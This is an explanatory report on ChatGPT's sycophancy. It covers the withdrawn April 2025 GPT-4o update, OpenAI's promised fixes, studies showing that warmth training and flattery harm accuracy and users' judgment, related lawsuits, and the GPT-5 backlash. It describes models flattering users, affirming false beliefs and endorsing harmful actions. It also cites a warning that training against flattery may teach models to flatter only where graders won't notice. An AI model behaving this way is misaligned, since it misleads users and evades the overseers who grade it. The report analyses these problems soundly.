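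Lambert has some sympathy for the decision. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and nearly all of them looked good. New models often feel odd in ways testers can't identify, and a company that held back every model that felt odd might never release one. He thinks having so many measurements made it easy to forget what they left out.

#### What the A/B test got right

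The test may have measured users' preferences quite accurately. Before OpenAI explained what had happened, Vox writer Kelsey Piper suggested that this was a "New Coke phenomenon", Nolan reported. Coca-Cola introduced New Coke, a sweeter recipe, in 1985 after it won taste tests, but customers demanded the old one back. Piper wrote that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that users hate it when every answer flatters them.

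Users came back more often with HH, which complicates that explanation. If they were tiring of it, they should have come back less. Perhaps the test was too short for them to tire of it, or perhaps most of them did like it and the people complaining on X had different tastes. The blogger Sean Goedecke pointed out at the time that developers on X do not represent most of OpenAI's users. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* observed, with some alarm, that many users seemed to like the flattery.

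Likes and upvotes cannot settle this. Even 26,000 upvotes is about one for every 19,000 of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week, and many people may have upvoted the screenshot because they found it funny.

Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, described a similar division when she took questions on Reddit after the rollback. According to VentureBeat, she said some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-rich personality, especially for brainstorming and design, while others found it off-putting or cringeworthy. OpenAI has published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell how large either group was.

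Popularity alone would not have justified the release, because a user who likes hearing that they were right to stop taking their medication may sincerely give the response a thumbs-up. OpenAI said it had learned how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

Lambert reported that many well-respected people in AI suspected OpenAI had wanted the flattery all along and withdrew it only because of the backlash. He thought they were wrong. He had spoken to leading people who train model behavior at several companies, and said they were not thinking at all about increasing user retention.

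The Times investigation supports him only in part. By April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI. The staff who trained the model's behavior may not have been thinking about retention. But HH stood out partly because of return visits, so retention could influence the product without anyone intending to make it flatter people. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

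### What the rollback restored

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released on March 27. Weiss had called GG a suckup, and Crouse had written about it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates covered GG too. OpenAI had gone from a very flattering model back to a less flattering one, which was again the default for hundreds of millions of people a day.

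OpenAI could have restored a version older than GG. But GG was better than its predecessors at math, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains and had no quick way to remove the flattery while keeping them. Its two explanatory posts described the restored version as "more balanced", which was presumably true compared with HH. Neither post mentions that users had also complained about GG.

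GG is also evidence that formatting and flattery can change separately. Its responses were formatted more tidily, but users were calling it sycophantic within a month of its release.

It is harder to establish whether GG flattered people more than the January version did. Crouse blames the March update, and Weiss's "suddenly" suggests a recent change. But members of OpenAI's model behavior team had told The Verge in February that they wanted to eliminate "empty praise", so the flattery was not new. Flattery probably did not fall along with the emoji, and it may have risen.

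This fits the votes on Chatbot Arena, which favored a positive tone more than emoji. A company could cut the emoji and lose little approval, but it might lose more by cutting the praise.

With HH, the two may have increased together. Jang's description of an "emoji-rich" personality suggests that emoji had returned, at least for some users, although OpenAI's April release note does not mention formatting.

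### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI mostly promised changes to training and more choice for users in its first explanation, then focused on how it approves new models in its second.

| Problem in April | Promised change |
|---|---|
| Training relied too much on short-term feedback | Collect and use feedback in a way that gives heavy weight to long-term satisfaction; revise training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy |
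| No launch test measured sycophancy | Add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process; test more widely whether models follow the Model Spec |
| Good numbers outweighed testers' doubts | Explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch; give more weight to hands-on testing; allow problems of personality, reliability, deception or hallucination to block a launch even when A/B results are good |
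| The A/B test missed the problem | Improve A/B tests and offline evaluations; sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback |
| The release note barely described the change | Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations |
| One default had to suit 500 million people | Offer several default personalities and let users adjust ChatGPT through real-time feedback; explore "democratic" ways for the public to influence the defaults |

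The change to launch approvals addresses the most obvious failure, which was that OpenAI released the model in April even though testers had noticed something off. But it does not give testers a veto. OpenAI must still decide whether a vague feeling that a model is off outweighs good results, the same decision it got wrong with HH.

The promise about long-term satisfaction depends on how OpenAI measures it, which OpenAI did not specify in either explanation. Return visits are easy to count, but HH did well on them, so a company that treated them as evidence of satisfaction could make the same mistake again. Asking people weeks later whether the advice had turned out well would be a better test, though far slower.

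### Whether to train on thumbs data at all

OpenAI said thumbs data is "often useful" as a reward signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it did not promise to stop using it. It also said it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. On this view, the mistake in April was giving thumbs data too much influence and then failing to notice the result.

Some critics questioned training models on user feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, was glad that the company had published the details but considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, since nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that reward signals should never come from users. He reasoned that all reinforcement learning encourages a model to find shortcuts to a high score, so a model scored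 on math tests may learn to cheat on them, and when the score comes from people's approval, the shortcut is to manipulate people.

OpenAI's defense is about thumbs-down clicks and Lowe's objection is about thumbs-up clicks, so the two positions don't fully conflict. A company could try to satisfy both by training only on thumbs-down clicks, which might catch broken code, invented facts and answers to the wrong question. But some users also click thumbs-down when they're told something true that they didn't want to hear. In the business plan example, this training would probably still penalize the candid answer more than the flattering one.

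Shear's rule has drawbacks too. If no reward came from users, OpenAI would have to rely on hired raters, automated judges and its own staff to decide what makes a good answer. Automated judges have odd biases of their own, as the tests of reward models on bold text and lists showed, and raters may not know what a particular user needed. OpenAI could still use thumbs data to look for problems without training on it. For instance, staff could investigate a sudden rise in thumbs-down clicks on coding answers, and training would not reward the model for pleasing the people who clicked.

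Removing the signal would not guarantee candor. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Graders can only penalize the flattery they notice, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned her that training a model not to flatter might instead teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious".

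HH's flattery was easy to notice because its replies called people geniuses for proposing absurd businesses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote that people were discussing GPT-4o only because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and he expected later systems to be better at it.

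## What experiments found about warmth, flattery and accuracy

The April 2025 update made ChatGPT both friendlier and more flattering. A single answer can be warm without being flattering, as in the cover letter example, but warmth and flattery may be harder to separate in training. Researchers at Oxford trained models to be warm and counted their mistakes, and researchers at Stanford gave people flattering answers and measured their reactions.

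### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to reply more warmly: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. For training data, they took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public, balanced across factual, technical, creative, advice-seeking and other requests, and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They then compared each fine-tuned model with its original version.

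The 2025 preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the rewriting instructions. GPT-4o had to preserve every fact, add little length, and use no emoji or new bullet points, while expressing empathy, offering reassurance, and acknowledging and validating the user's feelings. The experiment therefore comes close to changing warmth alone. But validating someone's feelings is closer to agreeing with them than, for example, wishing them luck is, and a model trained to do it may start validating their opinions too. The researchers also compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, so the training data could contain a few softened facts.

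To check that the training had worked, the researchers used a program that estimates whether a reply sounds more like a friend or a stranger. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

Each model then answered questions with verifiable answers: 500 on general knowledge, 500 that invite common misconceptions, 500 on medicine and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge.

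After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues found an average increase of 7.43 points. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages and presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions. GPT-4o, the most relevant model for ChatGPT, lost much less accuracy than Qwen-32b.

A summary with the same title from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example of how the errors are worded. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models answer that the idea is a hoax, while a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

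### Sadness and false beliefs

People who confide in a chatbot rarely ask bare test questions, so Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the same questions with a personal sentence added. In that sentence, the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the chatbot, or said how much depended on the answer.

The researchers tested sycophancy by adding a user's wrong answer to questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Each model answered every question with and without the false belief. A model that didn't know the answer would fail both times, so any increase in errors came from answers that changed when the user's belief was added.

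| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap between the warm and original models widened by 60% when users expressed sadness, but anger and happiness made no clear difference. This is unfortunate because sad users are probably the ones who most want a warm reply.

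The false-belief results show that warm training increases sycophancy, but sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. In the analysis that produced the 12.1-point gap, the gap was still 6.8 points when the user had expressed no emotion and no belief for the model to agree with.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible causes. People often soften hard truths to be kind, so the text that models learn from may contain many examples of warmth combined with evasion. Or the people who rated answers during earlier training may have rewarded warmth over correctness. In either case, the model would already associate a warm style with vagueness about unwelcome facts, so training it to sound warmer would also make it vaguer about them.

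### Ruling out other causes

Almost any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers tested whether warmth was responsible for the errors. They retrained GPT-4o, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b on the same conversations, this time with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the originals to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

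This is the study's best evidence that retraining alone did not cause the errors, but it doesn't show that coldness makes a model accurate. The cold replies were also more direct, which may help with factual questions whatever the tone. The gap between warm and cold models therefore probably overstates how much warmth reduces accuracy, and comparing the warm models with the original ones is fairer.

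The length of the answers explains little of the warm models' increase in errors. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for this only reduced the increase from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except for the smallest, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A company that ran only those tests would probably have concluded that the warmth did no harm.

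Ibrahim and colleagues also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt, without retraining. The losses were generally smaller and less consistent, though they reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users expressed false beliefs. OpenAI has used both methods to change ChatGPT's tone. On this evidence, editing the system prompt is safer than retraining but still carries some risk.

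The study used only supervised fine-tuning and did not reward correct answers. OpenAI tries to reward them through reinforcement learning, which might prevent some of the loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm will have the same effect. They also acknowledge that real messages may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question. Their results are good evidence that accuracy tends to fall when developers train a model for warmth without trying to protect its accuracy.

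### How often models take the user's side

Many people ask ChatGPT questions that have no established correct answer, such as whether they were wrong to skip a friend's wedding. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of question in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They looked for what they call social sycophancy, or affirming a user's actions or self-image. A chatbot can flatter users in this way while contradicting them, as when it replies "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

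Researchers gave 11,587 prompts of three kinds to 11 models, including GPT-4o, and measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They found that the models did so 49% more often than people did.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This seems to mean 48 percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from 39%. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of actions. A reader who took "49% more often" as a relative increase would expect about 58%.

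Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers found similar results with other human judges, a useful check because Reddit voters may be harsher than most people.

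The remaining 6,560 prompts described harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved, 47% endorsed the action. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the prompts, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the actions overall. The neutral replies may still have done harm, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

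### What flattery does to the person reading it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined having written one of four Reddit posts, without knowing that voters had condemned the poster. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

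| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed author | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

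The effects were smallest in the live chats, the most realistic of the experiments. People have probably already thought about their own conflicts and are harder to persuade. Nobody knew who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated.

The experiments also had no group that received neutral advice or none at all, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. Either way, what the chatbot said in a single conversation influenced what people intended to do about a relationship.

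Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to consult it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not protect them from its influence. In one experiment, some participants got a warm, human-like reply and others got a neutral, machine-like one. Being told they were right influenced participants in both groups, and the warm style did not significantly change how right they felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how highly they rated the reply.

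### Why immediate ratings mislead

A user who clicks thumbs-up on advice about an argument does so before speaking to the other person. A programmer can run code and find out within a minute whether it works, but someone advised not to apologize to a sister may not learn for months that this was a mistake, and may never connect it with ChatGPT.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would do less damage if people could recognize flattery and mark it down. Some users did so in April 2025, when ChatGPT was praising absurd business plans. But the participants who called a flattering chatbot objective had evidently not noticed the flattery, which was no stronger than that of ordinary commercial models.

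In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the flattering replies higher in quality and were more inclined to return for more, much as users had favored the April update in OpenAI's A/B tests. But the flattering replies also left participants less willing to repair a relationship, an effect that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and visit counts would not reveal. Testing more users would not help, because a larger sample only measures more precisely what people like.

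Each participant had only one conversation, so the experiments can't show whether people eventually tire of flattery, as Piper's comparison with New Coke suggests they do. If they do, ratings collected over several weeks would correct part of the problem, but people who don't notice the flattery have little reason to tire of it.

### A month of using ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied longer use of ChatGPT shortly before the April update. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey, an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations, and a month-long trial.

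The survey drew 4,076 responses in November 2024, 1,743 from some of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode and the rest from a random sample of voice users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Both groups said they were sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, the heavy users slightly more so. OpenAI therefore had some warning, nine months before it replaced GPT-4o, that a change of personality could upset people. Respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up, so we can't tell from the survey how common such feelings were among all users.

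In the conversations, emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Even among about 6,000 heavy voice users, most rarely or never showed signs of it, such as seeking support or expressing affection, but for a small number these signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. These few users would barely change the averages in an A/B test.

For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 adults, of whom 981 finished. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. System prompts made the neutral voice more emotionally distant than the default and the engaging voice more expressive. The researchers also gave some participants personal topics, some impersonal topics and others no set topic.

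People who used ChatGPT the most had worse results. The top tenth socialized less by the end of the study and reported more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use, which includes compulsive use. But nobody had assigned them to use it heavily. They chose to, and the correlation has at least three possible explanations:

- Heavy use may have displaced time with other people and increased dependence.
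- People who were already becoming isolated may have turned to ChatGPT for company.
- Something else, such as a breakup or the loss of a job, may have caused both.

Participants' well-being at the start predicted how they felt at the end, which gives some support to the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. A trial that randomly asked some heavy users to cut back would help distinguish the two explanations.

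Comparing the assigned personalities gives better evidence of cause and effect, because participants received them at random. Phang and colleagues reported better outcomes with voice than with text after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT. That adjustment could mislead, since the type of chatbot may itself have affected how long they used it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of the trial, reported no significant effects from the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition.

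The trial found no clear sign that an engaging personality harms people within a month. With about 109 people in each combination of chatbot and topic, it would probably have missed a small effect, and it could not have measured effects on the few people who become most attached. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common combination among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most. It may have encouraged heavy use, but this group contained fewer than 100 people, so the result could also be chance.

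### Mental health crises and lawsuits

The study excluded users who said they were under 18, and the best-known lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a 16-year-old, Adam Raine. His family sued in August 2025 over his suicide. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

Seven more suits followed on November 6, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. According to Fortune (2025), they claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no history of mental illness, and that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. By contrast, a December suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut claims that the man responsible was already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025).

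In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Some of the cases do not concern deaths. Of the eight discussed in a court motion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five are wrongful death claims, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Across the 12 cases, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

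On October 14, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed more suits, which were separate but coordinated. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble earlier claims against Meta over social media. Two days after the states filed, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

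Some of the newer cases have little to do with flattery. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule to reduce their daughter's anti-seizure medication. If they are right, the fault was dangerous medical advice, regardless of ChatGPT's tone.

In late 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. The claim that ChatGPT caused or contributed to the deaths remains an allegation.

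OpenAI's admissions about the April 2025 update support only part of the plaintiffs' case. That update was live for only a few days, so most of the conversations in these cases were probably with other versions. And warnings about the 2025 update don't show that anyone had warned OpenAI about sycophancy before it first released GPT-4o in May 2024.

The experiments can't settle these cases either. Cheng and colleagues studied everyday quarrels, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without human users. Their results make it more plausible that a chatbot could affirm a distressed person's false beliefs, but they don't show what happened to any individual. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and some of them would have had a crisis during that time even without it. The courts have evidence that the researchers lacked, including individual conversations, and can examine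 how a particular person's state changed as ChatGPT's replies changed.

### Whether warmth and accuracy can go together

The experiments provide some evidence that warmth need not come with flattery. Cheng and colleagues produced warm replies that still expressed disapproval of what the user had done, so a model can clearly write such replies, though training one to do so reliably for millions of users is harder.

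Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, so that a kind answer with a false claim scores poorly. They also suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the way skilled therapists respond to clients. The researchers tested neither method and leave open whether such methods would preserve both qualities. Their own training replies kept the original content, and a model trained only to express the same content warmly may get little training in contradicting someone kindly.

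The evidence that a supportive style helps people is also limited. In OpenAI's survey, both groups of users credited ChatGPT with helping them cope with difficult situations. Participants in the month-long trial were, on average, less lonely at the end than at the start, though they also socialized less. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether their loneliness would have decreased without it.

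Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. This is evidence that such chatbots neither relieve isolation nor quickly make it worse, at least for the average user. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends.

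In August 2025 OpenAI said it had made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic. To test that claim properly, the company would need to include users who are sad and users who are wrong, because the warm models in the Oxford study did worst with those users.

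## August 2025: GPT-5 arrives and GPT-4o comes back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, just over three months after it withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o. The company had trained the new default model to flatter people less, and its tests suggested that this had worked. Within a day, so many users were asking for GPT-4o that OpenAI agreed to bring it back.

### A less agreeable model

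OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described the new model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with "fewer unnecessary emojis" and subtler follow-up questions, so at least some of the change in tone was deliberate.

In April, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped make GPT-4o more flattering. For GPT-5, OpenAI added a reward signal to discourage flattery. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the scores as the signal. It also trained the model not to agree in examples that would normally lead to too much agreement.

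On a fixed set of prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the Thinking version 0.040. The announcement reports this as a fall from 14.5% of replies to less than 6%. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users. OpenAI did not say how common they had been before, so a 69% drop could mean a fall from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. If the company used the same scoring method for training and testing, the results may somewhat overstate GPT-5's improvement.

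Penalizing sycophancy can accidentally make a model colder. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, with a weight of 0.4 on thumbs ratings, the candid answer scored 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a third answer is just as candid but warmer, and scores 0.74 because users like it better than the plain one. Developers then add a penalty for sycophancy, but their scoring method sometimes mistakes a friendly phrase for flattery.

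| Answer | Score before | Penalty | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid and plain | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Candid and warm | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Flattering | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The penalty lowers the flattering answer's score as intended, but the plain answer now scores higher than the warm one, although both are truthful. OpenAI has not said whether its scoring had this flaw.

OpenAI wrote in the announcement that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction, but that GPT-5 had made up for this with "other measurable gains". It did not say what those gains were. For people who wanted a different tone, it offered four optional presets: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd.

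### Everything else that changed that day

GPT-5 would have felt different even if OpenAI had left the personality alone, because OpenAI retired eight older models at once, without notice. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes release notes that list the models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, so a user returning to a chat from the day before could find a different personality. Only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan kept the old models in ChatGPT, though developers could still use them through the API, OpenAI's service for connecting other software to its models.

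OpenAI had also changed how ChatGPT chose a model. GPT-5 was a group of models with a router that automatically sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a Thinking model. The router failed on launch day, and Sam Altman wrote the next day that it had been down "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Plus users also complained about the new usage limits. Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits* reported that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could send 80 messages every three hours, and free users 10 every five hours, before ChatGPT moved them to the smaller GPT-5 mini. Plus users who manually selected the Thinking model could send it 200 messages a week.

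Any of these changes could make ChatGPT seem colder. A weaker model might give a short, generic answer to a painful question, and the user could not tell that a broken switch had caused it. In *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), Anand Chowdhary, cofounder of a software company, says of the router, "When it whiffs, it feels broken."

The broken switch can't explain all the complaints about GPT-5's tone, because they continued after Altman said the switch was working again on August 8. It is harder to separate dislike of the tone from the sudden loss of GPT-4o, since someone who has just lost a model they were fond of is unlikely to judge its replacement fairly.

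### What users missed

By August 12, users were calling GPT-5 "cold" and "blunt" and comparing it to an "overworked secretary" (Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you*). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguished two kinds of loss. Some people had built workflows around a particular model, and these no longer worked. Others had lost something personal. "4o wasn't just a tool for me," one Reddit user wrote in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, saying it had helped with anxiety and depression.

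A Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for role-play, creative work and "emotional nuance", and said the change to GPT-5 affected their ability to work. A novelist, for example, may find a model's warmth useful for work. Willison himself used ChatGPT mostly for research and code, and said he would not know how to test for emotional nuance.

The strongest reactions were about companionship. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview with OpenAI's Nick Turley, Alex Heath of The Verge read out several Reddit comments. One person was scared to talk to GPT-5 "because it feels like cheating". *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) found similar language in 150 Japanese and English posts from August 8 and 9.

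Other people were pleased. On launch day, a member of OpenAI's developer forum quoted the words "minimizing sycophancy" in the thread *Release of GPT-5* and replied "Right on", adding that the sycophancy of recent models had been scary. Turley said opinion was polarized, as some people loved GPT-4o and others felt just as strongly that GPT-5 was better. He was surprised by the backlash partly because he thought GPT-5 had dealt with much of the criticism of GPT-4o, "even vibes-wise". It probably had, but the protests came from different people than the earlier criticism.

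### A blind comparison

Surge AI, a company that sells training data and human evaluations to AI developers, tried to find out how much of the reaction was due to personality. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations about subjects such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. Each prompt went to both GPT-4o and GPT-5. The evaluators did not know which was which, so they could not mark GPT-5 down simply for replacing GPT-4o. Surge AI selected the models itself and connected to them directly, so ChatGPT's router and usage limits did not affect the results.

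Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. Surge AI calls this a "clear preference" for GPT-4o, which is too strong. If people were equally divided, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly one test in eight. It is safer to say that opinion was close to equally divided, even on the emotional subjects where GPT-4o ought to have had an advantage.

The evaluators noticed the differences that users had described. They praised GPT-4o's human-sounding phrases and its emoji, and sometimes found GPT-5's politeness too detached. But they found sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and only 2% of GPT-5's. This supports OpenAI's own results, which came from a different method. When one evaluator asked about a lack of success in dating, GPT-4o offered reassurance and GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback; the evaluator preferred GPT-5.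 Another evaluator found GPT-5's advice useful and logical but felt that GPT-4o had recognized the vulnerability behind the question.

Evaluators said both GPT-4o and GPT-5 sounded robotic in more than half of their responses, often because they used bulleted lists in conversations that should have felt like chatting with a friend.

The study is undated, and it used a version of GPT-5 that is updated along with the one in ChatGPT. If Surge AI ran it after mid-August, when OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, the launch version might have done worse. The evaluators also compared anonymous models, so they had no history with either one. The test therefore gives some evidence about which replies people like, but very little about what it was like to lose a model after a year of talking to it.

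### How GPT-4o came back

OpenAI began reversing its decisions on August 8, the day after the launch. At about noon Pacific time, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and promised to restore the model for Plus users and watch how much they used it. This timeline comes from Altman's posts, Neowin's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT changes following user feedback* and LatestLY's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 Update With New Modes*.

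| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 8 | Altman promises GPT-4o to Plus users, says the automatic switch is working again, and announces that Plus limits will double |
| August 9 | Plus and Team subscribers can turn on GPT-4o through a "Show legacy models" setting |
| August 12 | GPT-4o returns to the menu for all paid users; another setting restores o3 and GPT-4.1; users can choose "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking"; the Thinking limit becomes 3,000 messages a week |
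| August 15 | OpenAI makes GPT-5's default personality warmer |

Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o. Free users did not get GPT-4o back, so those who had depended on it had to subscribe or use GPT-5.

Turley told Heath that removing GPT-4o so suddenly had been "a miss". He said OpenAI had done it to simplify ChatGPT for ordinary users, who found it confusing to choose among models, and that cost had nothing to do with it. OpenAI had kept the old models for Pro subscribers because it assumed they were the power users who would care, but it had underestimated how many such users were on cheaper plans.

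This explanation fits a programmer who wanted o3 back, but it is less convincing for someone who had only ever used GPT-4o, never thought about the model menu, and wanted a familiar voice. Such a person may be an average user apart from their attachment to GPT-4o.

Turley said usage and growth were "looking great" four days after the launch, during what Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. He restored GPT-4o anyway, arguing that short-term decisions based on metrics can ruin a product and that the data might not show how power users felt. A few hundred thousand unhappy people would barely show up among 700 million weekly users, particularly if many of them kept using ChatGPT while they complained. Usage had also looked healthy in April, when people returned more often to a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had to withdraw.

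### Altman on attachment

In his first public explanation, an interview on August 8, Altman suggested that people who resisted the change wanted a "yes man", according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*. The paper also notes that many users found OpenAI's attitude condescending. Altman's description was partly fair, given GPT-4o's sycophancy scores, but writers who missed its prose and lonely people who missed its kindness did not necessarily want it to agree with them.

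Altman was more careful in a long post on X that TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* dates to August 11. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models users depended on had been a mistake. He also wrote that OpenAI had been tracking this attachment for about a year, according to the full text reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). He presented the post as his current thinking, not yet the company's official position.

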